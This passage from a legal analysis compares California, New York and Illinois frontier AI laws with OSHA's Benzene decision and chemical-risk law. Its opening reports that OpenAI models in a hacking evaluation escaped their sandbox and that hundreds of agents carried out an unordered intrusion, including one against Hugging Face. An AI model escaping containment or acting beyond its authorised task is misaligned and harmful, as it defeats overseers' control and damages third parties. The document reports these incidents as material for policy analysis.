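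KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to the test setting, reporting that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower than that. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED itself says the models "were not told to leave the building". If the exclusion doesn't apply, whether SB 53 covers the incident depends on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES's published remarks do not explain how it decided this. Its conclusion is defensible, since breaking into one company falls far short of a billion-dollar loss, but a reasonable official could have decided otherwise because hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack that nobody ordered,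 which is one of the pathways in the definition.

The same question will arise in New York and Illinois, because they define the four categories the same way California does. A shorter reporting deadline matters only if the event must be reported.

In May an OpenAI system tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library, and neither the university nor the state's justice department learned of it until a newspaper reported it four months later, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and a state representative have since proposed a bill that would require companies to report a loss of control within 24 hours. KANW's account mentions no minimum number of casualties.

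Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the summer, and these did not trigger California's SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was no secret that no company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

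Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill counted a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested as a safety incident if the behaviour increased the risk of a critical harm. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented anything. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in asking AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact. The legislators come from the three states with frontier AI laws, and they were asking for voluntary commitments in addition to those laws.

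Europe has a similar problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a reporting duty that "hinges on one definition", and suggests that legal uncertainty about its scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May. A developer that reads such a definition narrowly does not report the event, so officials have no report they could use to question that reading. California lets members of the public report incidents, but they would first have to find out about them.

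### Who has to prove what

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. The statutes don't specify a standard of proof for these suits, so the ordinary civil standard presumably applies, which requires showing that a violation more likely than not occurred. The attorney general has to prove different things for different types of violation, most of which don't require proof that any model is dangerous.

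| Who has to show something | What they must show | Does it require proof of a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, over a missing document | A large frontier developer failed to publish or send a compliant document | No |
| Attorney general, over an unreported incident | The event fits one of the four categories and the developer did not report it as required | Yes for deception, which requires increased risk; for catastrophic harm, the risk must have come true; otherwise no |
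| Attorney general, over a false statement about risk | The statement was materially false or misleading | Often, in effect |
| Attorney general, over a false statement about compliance | The developer's conduct did not match its claim | No |
| Attorney general, over a breach of the framework | The developer broke a commitment in its own framework | Only if the commitment depends on the level of risk |
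| Employee seeking protection (California and Illinois) | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No, a reasonable belief is enough |
| Developer accused of retaliation (California) | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway | No |
| Independent auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations | No |

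A suit over a false statement about risk comes closest to a trial of the risk itself. If a company publishes that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, the attorney general has to show that the model can, or at least that the claim was misleading given the company's own test results. The company has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. The statutes do not assign the burden of proving good faith, though courts usually put it on the party that relies on an exception. A company that ran poor tests and believed the results would probably argue that its methods were normal for the industry, and the court would have to decide how good a test for catastrophic risk ought to be.

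A breach of the framework is much easier to prove when the promise is specific. If a company promised two outside evaluations before every release and carried out one, the attorney general needs only the framework and the record of evaluations, whereas proving that a company failed to apply "appropriate" safeguards takes an expert. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, and a more careful company that makes detailed promises takes on greater legal risk. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" may reduce this problem a little.

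#### The employee

An employee who warns about a catastrophic risk needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, where a good-faith belief is enough. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency management agency, but it does not list journalists.

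Suppose an engineer who assesses incident risks tells California's attorney general in March that a test went badly, and the company dismisses her in April. Under SB 53, she must show in court that her warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It might produce a February plan to close her whole department. The company's standard of proof is more demanding than hers and is the highest in SB 53, but it applies to a personnel decision. Neither side has to prove that the model was dangerous.

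Illinois copied the protection but left out most of the means of enforcing it. California's act provides for court orders and attorney's fees, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees there can bring private suits over retaliation. The Illinois act has no such provisions. It also states that it creates no private right to sue, and its penalty section does not mention retaliation. An employee in Illinois would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

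Even in California, SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only the few employees who work on incident risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds an alarming result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

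#### The auditor

The Illinois auditor has better access to the evidence than anyone else outside the company. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer can require the auditor to work on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

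The audit covers only compliance with the section of the act on frameworks and disclosures, so the auditor reports whether the company followed its procedures and how good its internal controls are. A company that fully follows a weak framework should pass. The auditor cannot delay a release and does not have to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, but the attorney general could build a case on the auditor's description of material deviations.

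State officials may see less than the auditor does. The company sends them a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act entitles them to the report "with redactions" on request. Yet the act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public disclosure, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some.

### Penalties

The maximum penalties are similar in the three states, and in each state the court sets the amount according to the severity of the violation.

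| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Failure to hold an independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Same maximums |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed | $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed |

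These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer counts as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. Operating for a year without a disclosure statement would cost $365,000. Several violations could add up, but California's act has no clause making each day of a continuing breach a separate violation. None of the three statutes explains how to count violations when one bad test affects several documents.

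The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections do not cover them. They seem to face no fine for breaching these duties unless an attorney general finds another law to use.

The enrolled Illinois text also settles two points the senate's version left open. Under its penalty section, as in the other two states, a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage. Its definition of catastrophic risk still does not list fraud as a separate crime.

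### Complaints and investigations

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had written in the model's system card that, as a precaution, it was treating the model as having "High" cyber capability under its framework. It had not treated any earlier launch that way.

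According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than that a company follow a plan of its own choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The allegation remains unproven, but it illustrates the problem with unclear frameworks, since a court would have to interpret the company's own document to decide whether the company had violated it. The court could do this without considering how likely the model was to cause a disaster.

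The Hugging Face intrusion has brought a stronger official response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The announcement refers to the industry's compliance with "California laws" in general, so it isn't clear that the investigation rests on SB 53. A suit over a missing report would be awkward because Cal OES considers the intrusion not reportable, but the attorney general could still ask whether OpenAI followed its framework and described its safeguards truthfully.

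States without a frontier AI law have acted too. In a joint letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of attorneys general faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They demanded that it stop the testing that had led to the intrusion, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws. A demand to stop testing is more drastic than anything an official could order under SB 53, but the letter is not binding unless a court agrees with it.

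No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public so far. Companies may be complying, or nobody may be able to tell whether they are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the events of 2026 fit its prediction fairly well. A watchdog made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and New Mexico learned of the attempted breach at its university from a newspaper.

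*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi et al., 2026), gives a more favourable account. It presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma, since acting too early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, then uses the evidence they disclose to write better rules. The report also says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims.

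SB 53 fits the trusting part of that description better than the verifying part. It provides for reports, protects some employees and lets the attorney general sue, but it has no audits or inspectors, and Bonta's subpoena came only after OpenAI had made its role public. Singer and his colleagues accept that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the law is meant to gather evidence for later rules, the reporting gap is a serious defect, because the most informative event of the law's first year did not have to be reported.

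## The Benzene decision and the burden it placed on the agency

OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a permanent health standard. This duty comes from *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court decision that lawyers usually call the Benzene case. The justices accepted that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA lost because it had not found a significant risk at low ones.

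### How OSHA arrived at 1 part per million

Benzene evaporates quickly, and workers mostly inhale it as vapour. In 1976 American companies produced about 11 billion pounds of it for motor fuels, solvents, detergents, pesticides and other products. Since 1971 OSHA had limited exposure to an average of 10 parts per million of air (ppm) over an eight-hour day, a figure it copied from a national consensus standard.

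By August 1976 the agency's research arm, NIOSH, considered the link between benzene and leukaemia proven and wanted OSHA to set the limit as low as possible. But most of the evidence came from far heavier exposures. One group, Turkish shoemakers, had worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm. A 1977 study of two Ohio factories found that seven of 748 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 1.4. The researchers wrongly put the exposures at 15 ppm or less, the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, which made the study look like evidence of harm at low levels. They had relied on a 1946 report that described the air at one plant as safe, when 100 ppm counted as safe. A 1948 survey had found well over 100 ppm at the other plant.

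OSHA still issued the 1 ppm limit in February 1978, because its policy on carcinogens didn't depend on evidence about low exposures. The agency presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. It then set the limit at the lowest feasible level, meaning the lowest that industry could reach with available technology and at a cost it could survive. When OSHA proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit. It didn't ask whether 10 ppm was dangerous, and the answer would have made no difference under its policy.

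The rule was expensive for the number of people it protected. OSHA estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would have breathed less benzene. An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If so, the recurring costs alone would have been at least $100 million for each death prevented. OSHA rejected the estimate because it thought the data too uncertain for any such calculation, and said it had to choose the most protective limit in any case.

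### What the plurality required

The case depended on two passages in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, directs OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The government argued that this section alone required OSHA to go as low as it could without ruining an industry if nobody could identify a safe level. Section 3(8) defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and the government thought this definition added almost nothing.

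Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed. He wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Under his reading of the word "safe", a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call either unsafe. Every standard must fit the definition in section 3(8), so he concluded that OSHA must find a significant risk before it issues any permanent standard. Section 6(b)(5) determines how far the agency must go only after it has made that finding.

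Stevens also noted that, under the government's reading, OSHA could have imposed enormous costs over any of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in workplaces, for little or no benefit. He doubted that Congress would have granted so much power without saying so clearly, and he thought a statute that did grant it might be unconstitutional. The Senate debate supported his reading too. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health, but the Senate changed the word to "material" after Senator Peter Dominick asked whether that included mosquito bites in Florida.

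The burden that came out of this reasoning has four parts. OSHA had offered something on each, but not what the plurality wanted.

| What OSHA had to show | What it offered for benzene |
|---|---|
| A finding, before it regulates, that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit | A presumption that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk |
| That such a risk is more likely than not | An argument that industry had failed to prove any level safe |
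| Substantial evidence for the finding in the rulemaking record | Studies of much heavier exposures, and one small study at 2 to 9 ppm |
| That the new standard would eliminate or lessen the risk | An assumption that leukaemia falls as exposure falls, with benefits "likely to be appreciable" |

"Substantial evidence" is the test a reviewing court applies. Evidence meets it if a reasonable mind could accept that evidence as adequate, so a judge may have to uphold the agency's conclusion even if the judge would have reached a different one. "More likely than not" describes what OSHA itself has to conclude. Only three justices joined the part of the opinion containing that phrase, but later courts have applied it as law.

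The small study came from Dow Chemical, which had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when it would have expected 0.2. Apparently, none of the three had breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene. Dow's researchers doubted that benzene was the cause, because all three had probably handled other carcinogens and none of their more heavily exposed colleagues had died of leukaemia. OSHA called the result "consistent with" a risk, a much weaker claim than that the study had found one.

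OSHA argued that industry should carry the burden of proof, because otherwise the agency would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that whoever proposes a rule ordinarily has to justify it. Congress sometimes shifts that burden, as it did in the federal pesticide law, which requires manufacturers to establish that their products are still safe. But Congress had not shifted it for workplace standards, and OSHA could not do so by adopting a policy.

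The choice mattered because neither side could have proved its case with the studies available. If the true risk were one in 1,000, the expected number of extra deaths in a study of 594 workers would be less than one, which is too few to reliably detect or rule out.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The plurality denied that the burden would cripple the agency. Stevens wrote that it was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. He said a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapours that were 2% benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant and act on it.

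The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to judge the risks in between. He didn't make one in 1,000 a minimum, although the agency has since used it as a benchmark for a clearly significant risk. The benchmark is an individual worker's chance of dying, regardless of how many workers there are, so a risk can be significant in a factory with 50 employees even if the most likely number of deaths is zero.

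By this benchmark, an official could reasonably have called the industry's own estimate of the benzene risk significant. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers would add up to 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one for every 2,000 workers. Stevens acknowledged that OSHA might have thought two lives every six years worth saving, but the agency had never made that finding. He declined to say what findings the evidence could have supported.

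OSHA has more freedom in deciding whether a risk is significant than in deciding how large it is. The size of a risk is a question of fact, so OSHA must support its finding with substantial evidence. Stevens agreed with the dissent, in a footnote, that whether a risk of that size is significant depends "largely on policy considerations".

Even in its factual findings, OSHA may make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support, and it may err on the side of overprotecting workers. Suppose 100 ppm of a chemical causes 50 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and nobody has studied lower exposures. If harm is proportional to exposure, 10 ppm causes five extra deaths per 1,000. OSHA can use that estimate even though the body may cope better with small doses. It can also use animal experiments, as it did for vinyl chloride. For coke ovens it had much stronger evidence, an estimated 200 or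 more extra deaths a year among 21,000 workers.

OSHA could also require employers to monitor the air and offer medical tests at exposures below the legal limit. If the results showed that the limit was too lax, the agency would have evidence for a stricter one. Like most duties in the AI laws, these are information duties, and the companies in the Benzene case never disputed OSHA's general power to impose them.

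### Powell, Rehnquist and Marshall

Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fourth vote for requiring the threshold finding. Unlike Stevens, he thought OSHA had tried to make that finding as a fallback, and he considered it a close question whether the evidence was good enough. He would have let the agency rely on expert opinion where nobody could reasonably calculate a risk. But he also wanted OSHA to show that a standard's costs bore a reasonable relationship to its benefits. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, a case about cotton dust, the Court rejected that requirement but treated the requirement to find a significant risk as settled.

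Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the rule, for a different reason. He thought it was Congress's job to decide whether the statistical possibility of future deaths should ever be disregarded because preventing them costs too much, and that Congress had not done it. Congress could have told OSHA to weigh lives against costs, or to protect lives unless doing so would make an industry collapse. Instead it wrote "to the extent feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage" because each senator could see in it whatever he wanted.

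Rehnquist's objection rests on the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to somebody else. Congress can let an agency work out details, but it must supply an "intelligible principle" for that work. Rehnquist thought the benzene provision failed all three of the doctrine's purposes. Elected representatives had not made the important choice. The Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for OSHA's rules, had no guidance on how much risk to accept. And courts had no definite standard for checking the Secretary's answer. He wrote that legislators must make "the hard choices," as opposed to "the filling in of the blanks." He would have struck down the first sentence of section 6(b)(5) as it applied to any substance without an achievable safe level, and left Congress to try again.

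No other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion, but Stevens shared part of his worry. Stevens addressed it by reading a limit into the statute, while Rehnquist wanted Congress to write one. By Rehnquist's standard, the state legislatures made only half of the hard choice in their AI laws, since they set the size of the harm but not what probability of it to tolerate.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought Stevens had invented the threshold finding. He argued that Congress routinely puts phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and that courts had always read them as requiring rules to bear a reasonable relation to the statute's purposes. He also noted that the definition in section 3(8) was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill demanded perfect safety. If the definition had limited OSHA to significant risks,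 they would have had little to complain about.

He also described the scientific problem in more detail than the plurality did. Leukaemia can appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure to benzene. Few employers had measured the air decades earlier, so researchers could not match leukaemia deaths to the exposures that had caused them. Direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore not exist for the foreseeable future. Requiring OSHA to quantify the risk would either stop it from acting or push it into presenting speculation as knowledge. In the meantime, he wrote, the burden of medical uncertainty would fall on the worker.

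Marshall noticed, however, that the plurality's concessions might allow OSHA to issue the same rule if it reviewed the evidence and used cautious assumptions instead of relying on a policy. He was right about that, but he also predicted, wrongly, that the Court would eventually abandon the test.

### The same limit, with numbers

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), the agency's summary of its second attempt, again sets the limit at 1 ppm, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm, from 10 December 1987. This time OSHA estimated the risk, predicting 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for industrial hygienists. If risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit implied about 100 deaths per 1,000, or 100 times the plurality's benchmark.

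Even at the new limit, the predicted risk was 10 times the benchmark. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it did not consider a lower limit feasible. The burden therefore determines when the agency may start regulating, but the limit it sets may still leave workers with a significant risk.

The evidence had improved since 1978. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, estimated each worker's cumulative exposure by multiplying concentration by time, so 45 years at 10 ppm comes to 450 ppm-years, and 45 years at 1 ppm comes to 45. Leukaemia deaths were about 3.4 times the expected number in the whole group, about 1.1 times in the lowest exposure band (below 40 ppm-years), and about 66 times in the highest. The last figure is very uncertain, since even the estimate for the whole group had a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.4. But a steady rise with exposure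 is the kind of evidence OSHA had lacked. A full career at the old limit of 10 ppm would have put a worker in the highest band.

OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) cut the chemical's limit from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm based on animal and human data. In 2016 the agency tightened its limits on silica, the fine dust from cutting stone and concrete that scars the lungs. Industry groups argued that OSHA had not proved a significant risk, but in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected this and their other challenges. The court sent the rule back only on a point the unions had raised about removing sick workers from exposure.

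### The 428 substances

OSHA's most ambitious attempt to move faster failed. In 1989 it issued a single rule for 428 air contaminants, which tightened 212 existing limits, set 164 new ones and left 52 as they were. It sorted the substances into 18 groups by main health effect and estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the entire rule. The judges accepted that one rulemaking could cover many substances, but they required the agency to support each limit with its own evidence. The total of 683 deaths averages about 1.6 per substance, but it does not show whether any particular limit would save 50 people a year or none.

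Some of OSHA's explanations for individual limits were very thin. It apparently based its limit for bismuth telluride on a single animal study that had found almost no effects at several times that concentration. It cited no studies for vegetable oil mist. It often applied a "safety factor", setting the limit well below the lowest level at which anyone had seen harm, without explaining how it chose the factor.

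The unions had also challenged the rule because they thought many of the limits were too weak, and the court found support for this in OSHA's own figures. OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at the new limit for vinyl bromide and 3.7 per 1,000 at the new limit for carbon tetrachloride. The agency admitted that both risks were still significant and said it had not analysed them further because it lacked time and resources.

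Besides meeting the significant-risk test, OSHA had to show that each industry could meet the limits, and it had been careless about this too. To judge whether dry cleaners could afford a limit on their main solvent, it compared their costs with the revenue of the whole personal services sector, which included funeral homes, barbers and shoe repairers.

After the ruling, OSHA went back to the older limits, most of which it had adopted in 1971 and still enforces. Congress had allowed the agency to adopt existing standards without hearings during its first two years, so it had not needed to find a significant risk before adopting the 1971 limits. It did need to make that finding before tightening any of them.

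### Discipline or paralysis

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for specific substances under the full procedure. OSHA told the public that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take "decades" at this pace. But at 24 standards in about 17 years, 428 substances would take roughly 300 years.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that 58 OSHA standards from 1981 to 2010 had taken more than seven years on average to complete. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. The silica standard, which OSHA put on its regulatory agenda in 1997, also took 19 years.

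For benzene, 11 years passed between NIOSH's call for the lowest possible limit and the 1987 rule. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* covers the nine years between OSHA's first 1 ppm rule in 1978 and its second in 1987. It estimates that about 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 breathed more. The 370 are weaker evidence against the Court's decision, because exposures above 10 ppm generally violated the existing limit.

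The Benzene decision does not explain all of this delay. The auditors also pointed to other procedural requirements and to changes in the agency's priorities, and some of the 24 standards date from before 1980. Nobody knows how quickly OSHA would have moved under Marshall's reading, since it would still have had to hold hearings, prove feasibility and defend itself in court. But the decision requires a finding for every substance, which takes time, and companies can challenge each finding.

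The case for putting the burden on OSHA is strongest where the agency gave no reasons. As Powell pointed out in 1980, a worker gains nothing from a limit below the level at which the chemical does harm, and the money spent meeting it could have reduced a worse danger elsewhere. The Eleventh Circuit added that when an agency explains its reasoning, outside scientists can catch its mistakes. The vinyl bromide figures suggest that this can help workers as well as employers.

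The burden is harder to defend where the evidence can't exist yet. Workers go without a stricter limit while researchers look for it, and the companies that would lose the most from such a limit have little reason to speed up the research. The 1992 decision also struck down well-supported limits along with unsupported ones, and OSHA has never replaced most of them. If the test had let the judges keep the better limits, or leave the rule in force while OSHA fixed it, most of the pressure on OSHA to justify its limits would have remained, and workers would have lost much less protection.

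The test appears unchanged today. The Supreme Court has not adopted Rehnquist's alternative. In 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to Congress's delegation to OSHA of the power to set workplace safety standards, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected a nondelegation challenge to a telecommunications subsidy by six votes to three. OSHA's recent proposals tend to loosen its rules. In July 2025 it proposed relaxing respirator requirements in many of its chemical standards without changing the exposure limits.

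A 2024 Supreme Court decision may also make the next large rulemaking harder. It ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Eleventh Circuit had relied partly on that practice in 1992 when it allowed OSHA to combine hundreds of substances in one rule, so opponents could now contest combined rules as well.

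## Unreasonable risk in chemical law and in New York's deleted deployment ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals wherever people encounter them, whereas OSHA's powers are limited to the workplace. Under section 6, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can restrict or ban a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Congress never defined the phrase, and neither did New York's legislature when it used it in June 2025 in a clause that would have forbidden companies to deploy certain frontier models.

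### Weighing risk against cost

OSHA's finding of significant risk depends on a worker's chance of harm. For TSCA's first 40 years, whether a risk was unreasonable also depended on what it would cost to remove. In 1983 the federal auditors at GAO described the Act's targets as substances whose risk of injury outweighs their benefits to society and the economy. Courts borrowed a similar test from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. If P is the probability of an injury, S is its severity and C is the harm a regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers, a risk is unreasonable when

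P × S > C

The same chance of cancer could therefore be unreasonable in a roof shingle but reasonable in a rocket engine that nobody can build from another material.

The 1976 Act required EPA to have only "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical presented an unreasonable risk. But EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would protect people adequately, and its asbestos ban failed because it did not meet this requirement.

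### The asbestos ban in court

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 issued a rule that would have ended almost all uses in three stages by 1996. It estimated that the rule would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if future lives were discounted. It put the cost at $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million for each death prevented.

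In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of EPA's asbestos rule. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer and let EPA treat every type of fibre as equally dangerous. EPA lost mainly because it had not justified the remedy, whereas OSHA had failed to establish the risk in the Benzene case.

EPA had compared a world with no new rules to a world with no asbestos. The Fifth Circuit said it should have started with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and considered stricter ones in turn, calculating the costs and benefits of each until it found an adequate one. EPA had skipped the intermediate options because it believed no exposure was safe. The court said that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that EPA bore the heaviest burden of proof when it chose a ban, the harshest option.

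The average cost also hid large differences between products. Banning asbestos pipe would have prevented about three deaths over 13 years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos roof shingles would have prevented a third of one death, at $72 million or more per life saved.

Brakes were EPA's strongest case, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits, and the judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the dispute had been only about EPA's figures. But EPA had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop safely with non-asbestos replacements, and an engineering study it had commissioned did not settle that question. EPA had also declined to assess substitutes that might cause cancer themselves, including the vinyl chloride used to make plastic pipe.

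These criticisms are fair, but the cost-per-life figures are less reliable than they look. EPA had counted only deaths before 2000, and diseases caused by asbestos can take decades to appear. The court noted that a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the calculation ended. The ban's benefits were therefore probably larger than EPA calculated, by an amount nobody had estimated. After the hearings closed, EPA had also added estimates borrowed from similar jobs, which raised the number of deaths prevented from 120 to 168 without giving industry a chance to question them.

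The court left in place the ban on products that companies had already stopped making by July 1989. Rothschild (2024) writes that TSCA was long considered a dead letter after EPA's failure to ban asbestos. After ten years' work on asbestos had failed, EPA had little reason to try to ban a chemical it knew less about.

### A risk finding without costs

Congress rewrote section 6 in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", according to the U.S. Code. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical until it no longer presents that risk. Congress deleted the words "least burdensome", but EPA must still consider costs when it chooses among restrictions.

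The amendments also gave EPA deadlines and a rule for missing evidence. EPA normally has three years to evaluate a chemical and another two to issue a final rule, with limited extensions. Before the evaluation, it sorts chemicals into high and low priority. If EPA lacks the information to call a chemical low priority after an extended search, it must label the chemical high priority and begin a full evaluation, but it must still find an unreasonable risk before it can impose a limit.

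EPA's second attempt to regulate asbestos shows how the agency now finds a risk unreasonable. Its December 2020 evaluation covered chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported, and divided the substance's life cycle into 32 "conditions of use", such as cutting gaskets or replacing brakes. For each, EPA estimated how much asbestos people breathed and calculated their extra chance of cancer.

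For a worker, the calculation is

extra risk = concentration × share of time at work × breathing rate × potency

A worker exposed to chrysotile at OSHA's limit of 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, eight hours a day for 240 days a year, is exposed for about 22% of the year. EPA assumes that people breathe 1.5 times as much air at work as at rest, and it puts chrysotile's potency at about 0.061 for a 40-year career starting at age 16. The estimated risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.22 × 1.5 × 0.061, or about two extra cancers per 1,000 workers.

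EPA compares the result with a benchmark of one in 10,000 for workers and one in a million for consumers and bystanders. The risk to the worker in the example is 20 times the benchmark. EPA doesn't treat the benchmarks as strict cut-offs, because it also considers how certain the data are and who is most vulnerable. But the benchmarks give both sides a number to argue about. EPA found an unreasonable risk in 16 of the 32 conditions of use.

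In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, giving some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. For some of those uses it also set an interim workplace limit of 0.005 fibres per cubic centimetre, which lowers the calculated risk to one in 10,000. The rule is back in the Fifth Circuit. EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then withdrew the request in July. The cover of Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's September 2025 brief, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), lists chemical industry associations, a steelworkers' union and public health groups as petitioners.

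How EPA makes the finding is also in dispute. A 2024 rule required EPA to reach one conclusion for the whole chemical, without assuming that workers wear protective equipment. In September 2025, EPA proposed to return to judging each condition of use separately and to take protective equipment into account. Whether EPA counts the equipment can decide the outcome. If a worker's calculated risk is five in 10,000 and a respirator cuts exposure tenfold, the risk falls to 0.5 in 10,000, half the benchmark, provided the worker wears it.

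Congress has been considering wider changes too. House Republicans circulated a draft bill in January 2026, and EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies was due to expire that September, which gave both parties a reason to negotiate. Section 6 still opens with its 2016 wording in the U.S. Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures*, which includes laws passed by the current Congress.

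### Duties to test

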